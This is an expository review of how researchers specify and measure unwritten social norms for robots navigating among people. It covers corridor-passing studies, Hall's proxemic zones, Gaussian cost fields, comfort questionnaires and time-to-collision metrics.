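# Specifying and measuring unwritten social norms for robots that move among people

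## The problem of writing down norms that people follow without stating them

Social robot navigation is the study of how to move a robot to its goal through a space shared with people while respecting their safety, comfort and expectations. Early examples were two museum guides, RHINO in Bonn in 1997 and MINERVA in Washington in 1998. Their software treated visitors as obstacles that do not react (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, 2021). Companies have since tried out delivery robots for mail, parcels and pizza. People who walk near each other follow unwritten rules, but a robot's planner, the program that chooses its next movement, works only with numbers. Researchers therefore have to turn the rules into numbers, which is much of what makes the field difficult.

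### A robot and a walker in a corridor

A delivery robot 65 centimetres wide drives at 0.4 metres per second down the middle of an apartment building corridor 1.6 metres wide, and a resident walks towards it. The resident expects the robot to have noticed them and to move aside early enough that they need not break step. They expect it to choose the side that people in that country normally use, stay there, leave them room, and not make them do all the dodging. Few residents could list these expectations, but most would notice if the robot violated any of them.

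Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, tested how a robot should pass a person in a corridor. They did the study for Woven by Toyota, which was preparing the robot for a test city near Mount Fuji. They asked 42 employees to walk through a mock-up corridor past the robot, which had four behaviours. In three, the robot kept to the left and either held its speed, slowed down or stopped once the person was within 1.2 metres. In the fourth, it drove down the middle and moved to the left, the customary side in Japan, when the person was eight metres away. On a seven-point scale, the early move scored 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly better than all three alternatives. For politeness it scored 5.43, which beat holding speed and slowing down but not stopping. Walkers did not reach the end of the corridor any faster with the early move than with the other behaviours.

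All four behaviours avoid collisions by design, so collision avoidance cannot explain the difference in ratings. One participant felt secure "when I could feel that the robot was recognizing me". In a pilot with ten people, some felt anxious about a robot that already kept to the side at constant speed, because they could not tell whether it would suddenly change position. Participants found a sideways move at six metres uncomfortably close, and some found one at ten metres confusing. However, the early-moving robot also ended up 20 centimetres nearer the wall than the others, so some of its advantage may come from the extra room.

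A robot that only avoids collisions can still fail. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the "reciprocal dance", in which the robot fails to predict a person's movement and moves in a way that surprises them, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two sway from side to side. They also describe the freezing robot, which treats each person's future path as uncertain and unrelated to its own, concludes that every route is blocked, and stops, even though real walkers would have made room. In *Passing moments*, an ethnographic study, Wolfinger argues that order among pedestrians depends on people behaving as competent pedestrians and expecting those around them to do the same.

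Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people repeatedly pass a robot in a two-metre-wide hallway. One of the five planners they compared weighed only safety, progress and obstacles. Participants called the robot using that planner "hard to predict" and "almost always in my way". They also changed speed more abruptly around it than they did with planners that signalled which side the robot would pass on.

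### Norm, preference and regularity

The resident's expectations are of different kinds, and a researcher needs different evidence for each. A regularity is something people happen to do, a preference is something one person likes, and a norm is something people expect of each other.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the most exact account of the third idea in *The Grammar of Society*. She argues that a social norm exists when enough people believe that it applies to a type of situation, prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to follow it, and do expect this. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso distinguish two expectations behind that preference, an empirical one about what others will do and a normative one about what ought to be done. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is not a social norm by Bicchieri's definition because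 each person would continue even if the rest stopped.

Bicchieri also separates conventions from social norms in the strict sense. A convention solves a coordination problem, where people mainly want to match each other. Passing on the left is a convention, since neither walker cares much which side they use as long as both choose compatibly. A social norm applies where interests conflict. Giving way fits that description better, because each walker would gain a little if only the other gave way.

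Evidence of a norm has to include what people think they can demand of each other. Recordings of people walking show regularities, and questionnaires usually collect preferences, which vary from person to person. One of the Toyota participants, for instance, liked it best when the robot simply went past, while others wanted a visible sign that it had seen them. The online survey *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) comes closer than most to providing evidence of norms because it collected reasons as well as choices. Pedestrians preferred a cart to keep to the left of a corridor, which does not establish a norm on its own. But when respondents chose to clear the cart's path by stepping right, their most common reason was to avoid disturbing people coming the other way on the left, which concerns what other people are owed.

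Norms are hard to collect for two reasons. First, Bicchieri argues that people mostly follow them automatically and become aware of the beliefs behind them only when something upsets those beliefs. Second, people rarely do what a norm forbids. A thousand hours of footage may contain hardly anyone walking straight at a stranger, and the footage alone cannot show whether people avoid doing so because it is forbidden or for some other reason.

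### Eight principles, few numbers

A large group of researchers who met at a symposium in 2022 has made the broadest attempt to write these norms down. Their paper, *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025), observes that social norms are "often not verbalized" and proposes eight principles to use in their place.

| Principle | What it asks of the robot | Measure that Francis and colleagues name |
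|---|---|---|
| Safety | Do no harm to people, other robots or the surroundings | Collisions, damage, time to collision |
| Comfort | Cause no annoyance or stress | Distance zones at 0.45 m and 1.2 m; otherwise human ratings |
| Legibility | Move so that others can infer its goal | No figure; observers must be able to see the robot |
| Politeness | Be considerate, for example by not cutting people off | Human ratings |
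| Social competency | Follow local norms, such as the passing side | No figure |
| Understanding others | Predict and accommodate what others do | No figure |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or end a deadlock | No figure; staged scenarios |
| Response to context | Adjust the importance of the other seven to place, culture and task | No figure; the weights stay open |

Safety is the only principle with a measure that most people would accept as close to safety itself, and the paper adds that safety also has a psychological side, which collision counts leave out. The distances listed under comfort come from research on personal space, the area around a person that others are expected not to enter without reason. The remaining principles are stated only as goals. The paper describes the first seven principles as objectives to optimise and the eighth as setting their weights. For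 example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a hospital doctor may put speed ahead of politeness, but the paper does not specify by how much.

Their template for the corridor meeting, which they call Frontal Approach, shows this gap. The robot succeeds if it reaches the far side without a collision. The template lists comfort, legibility and politeness as the qualities to measure, and describes the ideal outcome as the robot going around people "in a socially acceptable manner", without saying what is acceptable. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since they want scenarios broad enough to cover whatever people do in real settings. They also recommend nineteen metrics, computed from a recorded path and used to judge the robot's behavior. They warn that what counts as a good value for many of these metrics depends heavily on the task and the setting.

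### Two ways of building a planner

One way to build a planner is to write down a cost, a number that grows as a path gets worse, and have the robot search for a cheap path. Mavrogiannis and colleagues give the general form:

total cost of a path = own cost + λ × social cost

The robot's own cost covers things like travel time and smoothness. The social cost depends on the robot's path and the predicted paths of everyone nearby, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. The paper deliberately leaves the social cost undefined, noting that its content is still being researched.

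The hallway robot of Goyal and colleagues runs this search twenty times a second, starting each time from the new positions. Its controller generates 250 candidate movements, each covering the next three seconds, and predicts where the person will be by assuming that they keep their present velocity. It then adds up the penalties for each candidate and steers by the ones with lower totals.

The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. The designer writes a numerical reward that adds points for reaching the goal and subtracts points for colliding or coming too close. The robot starts by moving more or less at random. Over many attempts, training adjusts its network so that movements that led to a higher total reward become more likely.

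A hand-tuned cost function can be inspected, but a person has to re-tune it to change the robot's social behavior, as Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoGuDiff*. A network trained by reinforcement learning has one way of behaving fixed in its weights, so changing it means redesigning the reward and training again. Both methods require a person to first choose a number to represent the norm.

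### From expectation to evaluation

The resident's expectation becomes a score in a published table through several steps, and each step can lose part of it. A researcher first chooses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something hard to measure. The proxy goes into a reward or cost, the planner turns that into movement, and an evaluator scores the movement.

People expect a robot to make room for them in good time. A common proxy for this is distance, which leaves out the timing. The benchmark *RESONATE* (2026), for example, uses the average minimum distance between the robot and the closest person as its measure of safety and discomfort. A robot that swerves when it is two metres from a person and one that changes lane at eight metres can pass at the same minimum distance, yet in the Toyota pilot the abrupt late move made people feel less safe. Francis and colleagues note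 that positions on the floor also leave out facial expressions, gestures and gaze.

Putting the proxy into a cost function requires a weight that sets, for example, how many seconds of delay a centimetre of clearance is worth. Pedestrians never state such a weight. Mavrogiannis and colleagues argue that safety and efficiency together still under-specify the task, because many different paths may score equally well on the two combined. Francis and colleagues also observe that a score summed moment by moment generally does not reflect the quality of the encounter as a whole.

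The planner then acts on predictions, and a constant-velocity prediction leaves out the person's willingness to step aside. Hardware also limits how the robot can respond. Toyota's robot can move sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second closes a two-metre gap with it in a little over a second. In that time the robot can shift less than 25 centimetres, so no cost function would make its late reaction look considerate.

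Evaluation can discard information that the earlier steps kept. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) computes its social metrics only over runs in which the robot reached its goal. The paper sensibly explains that collisions and timeouts are counted separately and would otherwise dominate the social metrics. But if a robot crowds someone and then runs out of time, the crowding doesn't affect its social score. Many papers also report little about people. In *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning work, 65% of papers reported success rate and 57% collision rate, while 30% reported separation distance and 27% comfort or intrusion. Researchers have tested whether such metrics match what people say by comparing them with ratings.

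### The social force model

One formula turns up at several of these steps. In 1995 the physicists Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that a walker moves as if forces were acting on them:

change in velocity = (v⁰e − v)/τ + push from other people + push from walls + random term

Here v is the walker's present velocity, v⁰ the speed they would like, e the direction of their goal, and τ the time they take to return to the desired velocity after a disturbance. The full model adds attractions, such as friends or shop windows. The forces represent the walker's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not physical forces. The simulations used a τ of 0.5 seconds and an average desired speed of 1.34 metres per second, and the repulsion from other people faded exponentially with distance. These terms were enough to make simulated crowds form lanes and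 take turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do.

The model reproduces regularities of crowds well, but its formula leaves out much of what the resident expects in the corridor. With the published values, a person standing half a metre away produces a push of about 1.3 metres per second squared, and one standing 1.2 metres away produces about a tenth of that. At eight metres the push is practically zero, even from someone walking straight towards the robot, so the model would not produce the early move that the Toyota participants liked. If the two meet exactly head-on, the push acts along the line between them and only slows them down. The random term then determines which side they pass on, because the formula contains no custom of keeping left.

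Researchers nevertheless use it in three roles. It serves as a planner in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), where a robot passes walkers in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and the experimenters then ask them about comfort, smoothness, distance and speed. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) uses a predictive version in a similar hall with ten young men. The experimenters told the men to react as if the robot were a bicycle on a sidewalk, which gave them an expectation they might not otherwise have had.

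The model also moves the simulated pedestrians in test programs such as PedsimROS and MengeROS, which *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* (Gao and Huang, 2022) describes in its review. It also yields a metric called social work, defined in *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025). This metric adds up the strength of the forces that people and obstacles exert on the robot along its path, and of the forces the robot exerts on each pedestrian within five metres. *RESONATE* divides the total by the length of the run.

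A robot can therefore plan with social forces, practise among simulated people who move by social forces, and be scored on the social work metric. High scores would show that the planner, simulator and metric are consistent with each other, but not that a resident in a real corridor felt the robot had made room in time.

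## Personal space

Many of the distances that robots keep from people go back to *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). In that book, the American anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones according to what people do in each. He used the term proxemics for the study of how people perceive and use space.

### How Hall arrived at the zones

Hall began by talking to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still. When both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured how far apart they were. They found eight distances between a whisper and a shout. After watching people in social situations, Hall decided that eight was too many and kept four.

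| Zone | Outer limit | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 18 inches (0.46 m) | People notice each other's warmth and breath, and speak very quietly |
| Personal | 4 feet (1.22 m) | People can touch; at the outer edge their fingers meet if both stretch out an arm |
| Social | 12 feet (3.66 m) | Colleagues work together, and people do impersonal business |
| Public | None | Speakers address an audience |

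The limits of these distances fall where what people can sense of each other changes. For example, whether they can feel each other's body heat separates intimate distance from the rest. Hall adds in *Proxemics* (1968) that people set these distances unconsciously, so asking them directly reveals little. He once asked his students how close a third person could come before intruding on two people who were talking. The Americans knew they could tell when it happened but could not define it. A German student and an Italian who had worked in Germany both answered seven feet without hesitating.

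Hall derived the zones by observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, many of whom worked in business or the professions. He called the result "only a first approximation" and wrote that it did not represent even Americans in general. He also noted that noise, dim light and anger make people move closer together.

Hall thought cultures differed in the zones themselves as well as in their sizes. As a student in Colorado, he once stood talking on the doorstep of a building where a Prussian artist had his studio. The artist, who was fifty or sixty feet away, crossed the room and shouted at Hall for coming in without greeting him. An American would have considered Hall still outside, but by the artist's custom he had already intruded. Much of Hall's evidence about other cultures consists of anecdotes like this one, and he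 admits in *Proxemics* that he was rarely certain he had read other cultures correctly.

### From zones to numbers

Roboticists usually round the first two limits to 0.45 and 1.2 metres, and often give the third, about 3.6 metres, as 3.5. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006), in *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, turned the zones into rules for a corridor. When the robot enters an oncoming person's social zone, it moves to the right. It stays clearly to the right while passing and returns to its course only afterwards. If the corridor is too narrow for it to stay out of the personal zone, it moves as far right as it safely can.

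Researchers also use the zones to score a path after the event. The simplest metric is the minimum distance, the smallest distance between robot and person at any moment of the run. It captures one instant, so a robot that slips past at 60 centimetres scores the same as one that hovers there for a minute. Another common metric does include duration:

share of time in a zone = time spent at distances within that zone / total time of the run

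The share of time a robot spends in the personal zone depends on how long the run is. If the robot first drives down an empty corridor, the share falls, although the encounter is unchanged.

Planners often use a Gaussian cost field, a smooth hill of cost centred on the person:

cost(x, y) = A · exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²)

Here x is the distance in front of or behind the person, y is the distance to the side, A is the height of the hill, and the two σ values set its width in each direction. If both are 0.45 metres, the cost is 61% of its peak at 0.45 metres and 3% at 1.2 metres. Unlike a zone, the hill has no edge, so the cost keeps falling as the robot moves further away. Designers can extend the hill further in front of the person by using a larger σ there than behind. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, draw a space of this kind with front, side and rear extents in the ratio 1 : 0.67 :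 0.50. They take the ratio from a model by Rachel Kirby, but they measured only the front and use the other two values for illustration.

### Between centres or between edges

These measures all depend on where the distance starts and ends, which differs between papers. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human when Passed*, measure from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. Pacchierotti and colleagues' formula adds half the robot's width, so their distance starts at the robot's side, but it treats the person as a point. If that point is the middle of the body, a setting of 0.2 metres would leave almost no gap between the robot and a person with shoulders 41 centimetres wide, about the average Neggers and colleagues measured.

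Suppose a vehicle 65 centimetres wide drives in a straight line past a standing person who is 41 centimetres wide. The run starts three metres before the person and ends three metres after, the speed is constant, and the centres are 80 centimetres apart at the closest point. Treating both bodies as circles gives these scores:

| Metric | Between centres | Between edges |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 0.80 m | 0.27 m |
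| Time in the intimate zone | 0% | 19% |
| Time in the personal zone | 30% | 32% |
| Time in the social zone | 70% | 49% |

Because they measure distance differently, one evaluator would report that the robot never entered the intimate zone, and another that it spent almost a fifth of the run there. Minimum distances from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers also give the widths of the bodies or describe how distance was measured.

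### What distances people accept from robots

Pacchierotti and colleagues asked ten people to walk down a corridor 2.5 metres wide towards a robot driving at 0.6 metres per second. At six metres the robot began to steer right, to pass them at a distance of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres. Each person experienced each passing distance twice and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The widest distance scored best, with a mean of 4.25. The researchers took this as support for the idea that people want robots to stay out of their intimate zone. But all three distances are inside that zone, which extends to 45 centimetres, so the experiment compared degrees of intrusion and did not test the border itself.

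Besides keeping the robot farther away, the wider settings made it swerve more, which people read as a sign that it had noticed them. At the narrower settings, a person's own step aside sometimes left enough room for the robot to drive on without swerving. One participant complained that "it was not reacting to my presence but just going its way". Others found the largest swerves unnecessary, and one felt that the robot "was paying too much attention to him". The five participants from technical fields slightly preferred 0.3 metres, but that group is too small to prove much.

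Neggers and colleagues had participants stand still while a robot passed in front of them, behind them or on either side at 0.35 metres per second. Pepper, a humanoid 1.21 metres tall, passed 20 people at 50, 70 or 90 centimetres, measured between centres. A wider, box-like vehicle passed another 21 at 60, 80 or 100 centimetres. After each of 24 passes, participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7. Comfort rose with distance for both robots and was about the same on the left and right sides. Average comfort with Pepper was 5.47 when it passed in front and 4.19 when it passed behind. For the vehicle, the averages were 5.36 and 4.87.

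They then fitted an upside-down Gaussian to the ratings:

comfort = 1 + a · (1 − exp(−d²/2σ²))

Here d is the distance between centres, a is how far comfort can rise above the bottom of the scale, and σ sets how quickly it rises. Comfort falls short of its maximum by a · exp(−d²/2σ²), which has the same form as the cost field, so a planner can use the fitted values directly. For Pepper passing in front, a is 6.15 and σ is 41.5 centimetres, which gives a comfort of 4.2 at 50 centimetres and 6.6 at 90. For Pepper passing behind, a is 3.92 and σ is 35.7 centimetres, which gives a comfort of 3.5 and 4.8 at the same distances.

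The curve for passing behind levels off at 4.92, which would mean that a robot passing behind someone at any distance is no more comfortable for that person than one passing in front at 59 centimetres. This cannot be true of a robot ten metres away, so the formula is a poor guide beyond the narrow range of distances tested. When the robots passed at the side, the gap between the two bodies was about 5 to 47 centimetres, almost entirely within the intimate zone if measured between edges. People still rated these passes fairly highly. The pass in the table above would score about 5.2 out of 7 on the fitted curves for the vehicle.

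The formula contains no radius either, so someone has to decide how much comfort is enough before drawing a boundary. For Pepper passing in front, a comfort of 3.80 corresponds to 46 centimetres and a comfort of 5.55 to 68. Neggers and colleagues suggest accepting the lower level where the robot's efficiency matters more. They also plotted ratings from four experiments with three robots against the gap between edges, and the ratings followed roughly the same curve. This is a good reason to measure between edges when comparing robots of different widths.

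Both of their robots were slow. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) reports that other experiments by Neggers's group found that people want more distance from a faster robot. Jafari and colleagues had a robot pass 32 walkers at 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second. Comfort rose sharply at minimum distances of around half a metre and levelled off at larger distances.

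### Robots with arms, faces and legs

A robot's shape can change while it approaches, and this may affect how close people let it come. Gao and colleagues seated 41 people in front of a humanoid 1.18 metres tall, which walked straight towards them from 3.5 metres away with its arms either hanging down or reaching 25, 35 or 45 centimetres forward. Participants clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance that felt comfortable. On average, they stopped it at 62 centimetres in a narrow room and 66 in a wider one when its arms were down, and at about 98 centimetres in both rooms when its arms were fully extended.

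Part of this increase arises because the researchers measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. The arms reached 45 centimetres further forward, but the average distance grew by only 31 to 36 centimetres, so on average people let the robot's hands come nearer than they had let its chest. The more cautious participants reacted more strongly. For each arm position, the paper calculates a distance that would satisfy 80% of people, meaning that only one in five had stopped the robot further away. This distance grew by 59 centimetres, from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, which is more than the arms' extra reach.

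Room size had no detectable effect on where people stopped the robot, but 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by its nearness in the narrow room, and comfort ratings were slightly lower there. A study that measured only stopping distance would have missed these differences.

Distance mattered much less with Ameca, a humanoid 1.87 metres tall with a silicone face. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 people chatted with it for three minutes at each of four distances, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres. Average comfort fell only from 8.32 out of 10 at 2 metres to 7.64 at 0.5 metres, while individual scores ranged from 2 to 10. Ameca stayed in one place, and everyone started at 2 metres, so participants had nine minutes to get used to it before they sat at the closest distance.

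The direction a four-legged robot faces seems to affect how much distance people keep from it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 32 people in *Understanding Dynamic Human-Robot Proxemics in the Case of Four-Legged Canine-Inspired Robots*. According to Jafari and colleagues, people kept further away when the robot moved sideways or gazed at them. The test site can also affect these distances. *Safe Spot* (2024) used a corridor partly because it forced people close to a four-legged robot, so the distances recorded there depend on the corridor's width as well as on what people want.

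### Where a radius breaks down

In a full lift, strangers stand at what would normally be intimate distance. According to Hall, they make this tolerable by keeping their hands at their sides or on a rail, fixing their eyes on nothing in particular, and drawing back or tensing their muscles if they touch someone. A distance metric would record an intrusion for the whole ride, even for a passenger who does everything the others expect. To judge a robot in a lift, an evaluator would need to measure things like how still it stays and where its sensors or face point.

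People who all stand at least 1.2 metres apart, measured between centres, can reach a density of at most 0.8 per square metre, even when perfectly arranged. In any denser crowd, some people are already inside each other's personal zones, and a planner that treats those zones as forbidden may find no route and freeze. Hall argued that no universal index of crowding exists, and that what crowds one people does not necessarily crowd another. If he is right, researchers cannot prevent this freezing by finding one density at which to shrink the zones everywhere.

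To hand over an object, a robot must come within reach and hold out an arm. In the study by Gao and colleagues, people stopped the humanoid earliest when its arms were outstretched. They were not waiting to receive anything, so someone who wants the object may react differently. Gao and colleagues propose that the robot stop at 1.47 metres, lower its arms and continue to 1.10 metres. They estimate that 8% of people would stop the robot there, against 36% if its arms stayed out. However, the experiment did not test how people react when the arms move, and the robot would have to raise one again for a handover. *Socially Acceptable Behaviour for Robots Approaching Humans using an Adaptable Personal Space* (Jeppesen, Bodenhagen and Krüger, 2017) instead changes the cost field according to where the person's hands are.

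People in conversation share a space that belongs to no one person. Hall describes an invisible boundary that Americans accept around two or three people who are talking. If two people talk 2.6 metres apart, a robot that drives between them can stay 1.3 metres from each, measured between centres. It never enters either personal zone and its Gaussian cost is close to zero, even though it has driven through the space they share. The same thing happens when a robot passes between a person and the notice board they are reading, an example from Repiso, Garrell and Sanfeliu's *Real-Life Experiment Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Collaborative Navigation Tasks*.

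Repiso and colleagues score the position of a robot that accompanies or approaches people, using regions that depend on the task. The robot gets full marks in the best position for the task, half marks elsewhere in the area of interaction, and none if it enters someone's personal space or strays too far to seem involved. The regions move with the group. They handle more cases than a circle does, but the designer has to know which activity is going on.

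Studies disagree about whether people need more space from a robot in front of them or behind them. Neggers and colleagues found that people were less comfortable with a robot behind them, the opposite of what Kirby's ratio implies. In *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation*, people wanted more distance from a robot approaching from the front than from one approaching from behind, whether they sat or stood. The robots' motion may partly explain the difference, since Neggers's robot passed by people and the other approached them. Research on people also offers reasons for both results. Eye contact makes an encounter in front more intimate, which people can offset with distance, but they cannot see what is happening behind them. Some of Neggers's participants heard the robot and felt the floor vibrate without knowing where it was going, an uncertainty that extra distance would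 only partly relieve.

### A norm or an average

Hall regarded spacing as something people hold each other to. He called behaviour such as keeping eye contact at social distance "culturally conditioned and entirely arbitrary" but also "binding on all concerned". His limits in feet, however, summarise the habits of one group of Americans, so in the terms of the previous section they describe a regularity.

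The robot experiments mostly measured preferences, such as how comfortable a participant felt or when they clicked the mouse, not what distance a robot should keep from people in general. Averaging these preferences can produce a distance that suits few people. In studies by Walters and colleagues, which Neggers and colleagues review, about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot inside the 45-centimetre limit, while others preferred distances around 1.2 metres. Walters's explanation was that the first group did not regard the robot as a social being. If so, they may have thought that the norm did not apply to it. In another study, older people stopped a small humanoid robot at 1.6 to 1.8 metres.

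Gao and colleagues' 80% boundary is more informative than an average because it shows what share of people the robot is likely to bother. But the researchers chose the 80% figure, and their participants might have thought that one person in five was too many to bother.

A fixed radius doesn't account for timing or for the reason someone comes close. In the pilot by Shiba and colleagues, the late sideways move that felt too close began well outside the social zone. A stranger standing 60 centimetres away has an obvious reason to be there in a full lift but not on an empty platform. A planner with a fixed radius treats these two cases alike unless its designer adds a rule for when the radius applies.

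## Comfort

Roboticists care about distance mostly because they expect it to affect comfort, which Francis and colleagues define as the absence of annoyance and stress. They note that a robot can make people uncomfortable by driving at the wrong speed, jittering, cutting someone off or moving its head unexpectedly. A robot could therefore keep well clear of everyone and still be unpleasant to walk past.

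### Comfort, safety and acceptance

*Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) defines safety as how unlikely the robot is to cause harm, and acceptance as how willing people are to interact with it. People can be uncomfortable around a robot that is safe or that they accept. A jittery robot may annoy someone even if it could never hurt them, and a hospital patient may accept a robot because it brings their medicine but still tense up whenever it passes.

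Perceived safety is harder to separate from comfort. *Safe Spot* describes it as how dangerous a user thinks the robot is and how comfortable they feel, and adds that people can feel unsafe when there is no physical risk. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists comfort as one of six influences on perceived safety, along with familiarity, predictability, transparency, trust and a sense of control. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) argues the reverse, that a robot has to make people feel safe to make them comfortable. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* uses "comfort" and "subjective safety" interchangeably.

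Confusing fear with annoyance matters because the two need different remedies. A delivery robot that slows down may reassure a resident who is afraid of it, but it will irritate one who is stuck behind it. A questionnaire only about danger would miss the second resident's complaint.

### Asking people

Researchers usually measure comfort with a questionnaire after the encounter. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, walkers gave each pass four scores from 1 to 5, including one for the statement "I felt comfortable with how the robot moved as it passed me". Separate scores help researchers identify what bothered people.

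Some items combine safety and comfort. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) asks people whether the robot kept "a safe and comfortable distance", which is hard to answer for someone who felt safe but crowded. Jafari and colleagues describe a scale on which 1 meant the most dangerous interaction and 5 the most comfortable, so a walker who found the robot harmless but irritating had no obvious number to choose.

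Many studies use the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS, which asks how closely people associate 18 words with robots. Six of the words measure discomfort: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive. The other twelve measure warmth and competence. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) notes that the scale's designers did not explicitly define discomfort. A standard list makes studies easier to compare, but the discomfort words describe the robot, not the person's state. None of them means "annoying" or "in my way", so the scale covers the stress in Francis and colleagues' definition better than the annoyance.

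Ratings also depend on who gives them. Researchers at the symposium behind Francis and colleagues' paper reported that people new to robots forgave fewer errors than robot researchers did, and that the staff who looked after the robots every day forgave the most. Experiments often recruit on campuses, where many volunteers are already familiar with robots. A single rating given after an encounter also cannot show when discomfort began. Signals such as heart rate could in principle show this. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) reviews an experiment in which physiological signals were effective for measuring perceived safety, although people's personality and gender also influenced how safe they felt.

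### Watching how people walk

How people move can reveal reactions that they do not report or even notice. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, use two such measures. One is the walker's average acceleration, which rises when they speed up or slow down suddenly. The other is path irregularity:

path irregularity = unnecessary turning in radians / length of the path in metres

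Turning counts as unnecessary when it points the walker away from their goal. Someone who walks straight to a table scores close to zero, and a detour around the robot raises the score. Both measures assume that people walk smoothly and directly when they are comfortable.

Neither measure shows why a person turned. They may have been frightened, politely making room, or avoiding another person. Someone who dislikes the robot but has work to do may walk past it without changing their stride.

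*Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* estimates discomfort from the paths alone. It draws a rectangle in front of the robot and each pedestrian, as wide as the robot or person and longer at higher speeds. The metric is the share of the run during which the robot's rectangle overlaps a pedestrian's. Unlike a circle around the person, the rectangles account for speed and heading, but the paper assumes that an overlap is uncomfortable without checking whether it is.

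### Being in the corridor and watching an animation

Developers often judge a robot's behaviour from above, as moving shapes on a screen. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge the same path differently when they see it from within the scene. In the study, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets and watched a robot drive through two groups of three pedestrians. They saw each version of its behaviour from overhead, through the eyes of the walker it passed most closely (0.95 metres), and through the eyes of the furthest walker (2.53 metres). Participants then rated how well words such as "scary" and "creepy" described the robot.

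This disturbance score, averaged over three versions of the robot's behaviour, was 2.7 out of 7 from the nearest walker's position and between 2.2 and 2.3 from both overhead and the far walker's position. The overhead view therefore approximated the far walker's reaction but understated that of the nearest walker, who was most affected. The differences were statistically significant but small, and a real robot, with its noise and weight, might produce larger ones.

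In one version, the robot slowed down and nodded at the participant. At the nearest position, this raised its score for words such as "warm" and "friendly" from 3.50 to 4.48. The disturbance score did not fall and was, if anything, slightly higher. People can evidently find a robot friendlier without finding it less unsettling, so a likeability score cannot replace a discomfort score. The robot always slowed down when it nodded, so it is unclear which of the two people liked.

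*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared taking part with watching a video, both in a real laboratory and in a simulated copy of it. Four groups of 40 people rated the robot on RoSAS after two tasks, following it around obstacles and inspecting artworks with it. Discomfort did not differ significantly between the groups, and the two near-significant differences ran in opposite directions. In the following task, people who watched a video of the simulation gave the robot a higher discomfort score than people who followed the real robot (2.47 against 2.17 out of 7). In the art task, people who watched a video of the real robot gave it a lower score than people who had been in the room with it (1.71 against 2.06).

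If those differences are real, researchers cannot correct video ratings by adding a fixed amount. The study does not contradict Agrawal and colleagues, though. Its real-world videos came from cameras on participants' chests, so viewers saw roughly what the participants had seen. The robot was also helping people and caused little discomfort in any group, which left little room for differences to appear.

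### Speed, distance and time-to-collision

Jafari and colleagues studied which features of a robot's movement are associated with discomfort. Their 32 volunteers, 22 men and 10 women with an average age of 26, each walked towards the robot five times in a hallway. The robot drove at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, for half of them and at 2.8 for the other half. The volunteers believed it was driving itself, but a hidden operator was steering it around them by remote control. The researchers chose high speeds because they expected ratings of slower robots to vary too much from person to person. Of the 160 trials, 158 produced usable data. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one.

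They compared the ratings with six variables, including projected time-to-collision, which the group had earlier used to study electric scooters:

projected time-to-collision = distance between robot and walker / speed at which that distance is shrinking

Ordinary time-to-collision applies only when two things are on course to hit each other, but the projected version also covers near misses. When a robot driving at 1.4 metres per second and a person walking at 1.3 are three metres apart and head-on, the projected time is 1.1 seconds. With the faster robot, it is 0.7 seconds. As the two draw level, the distance between them stops shrinking and the value rises sharply, so it is lowest shortly before they pass.

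For two parties who keep to straight, parallel paths, the lowest value follows from the definition:

minimum projected time-to-collision = 2 × sideways distance / combined speed

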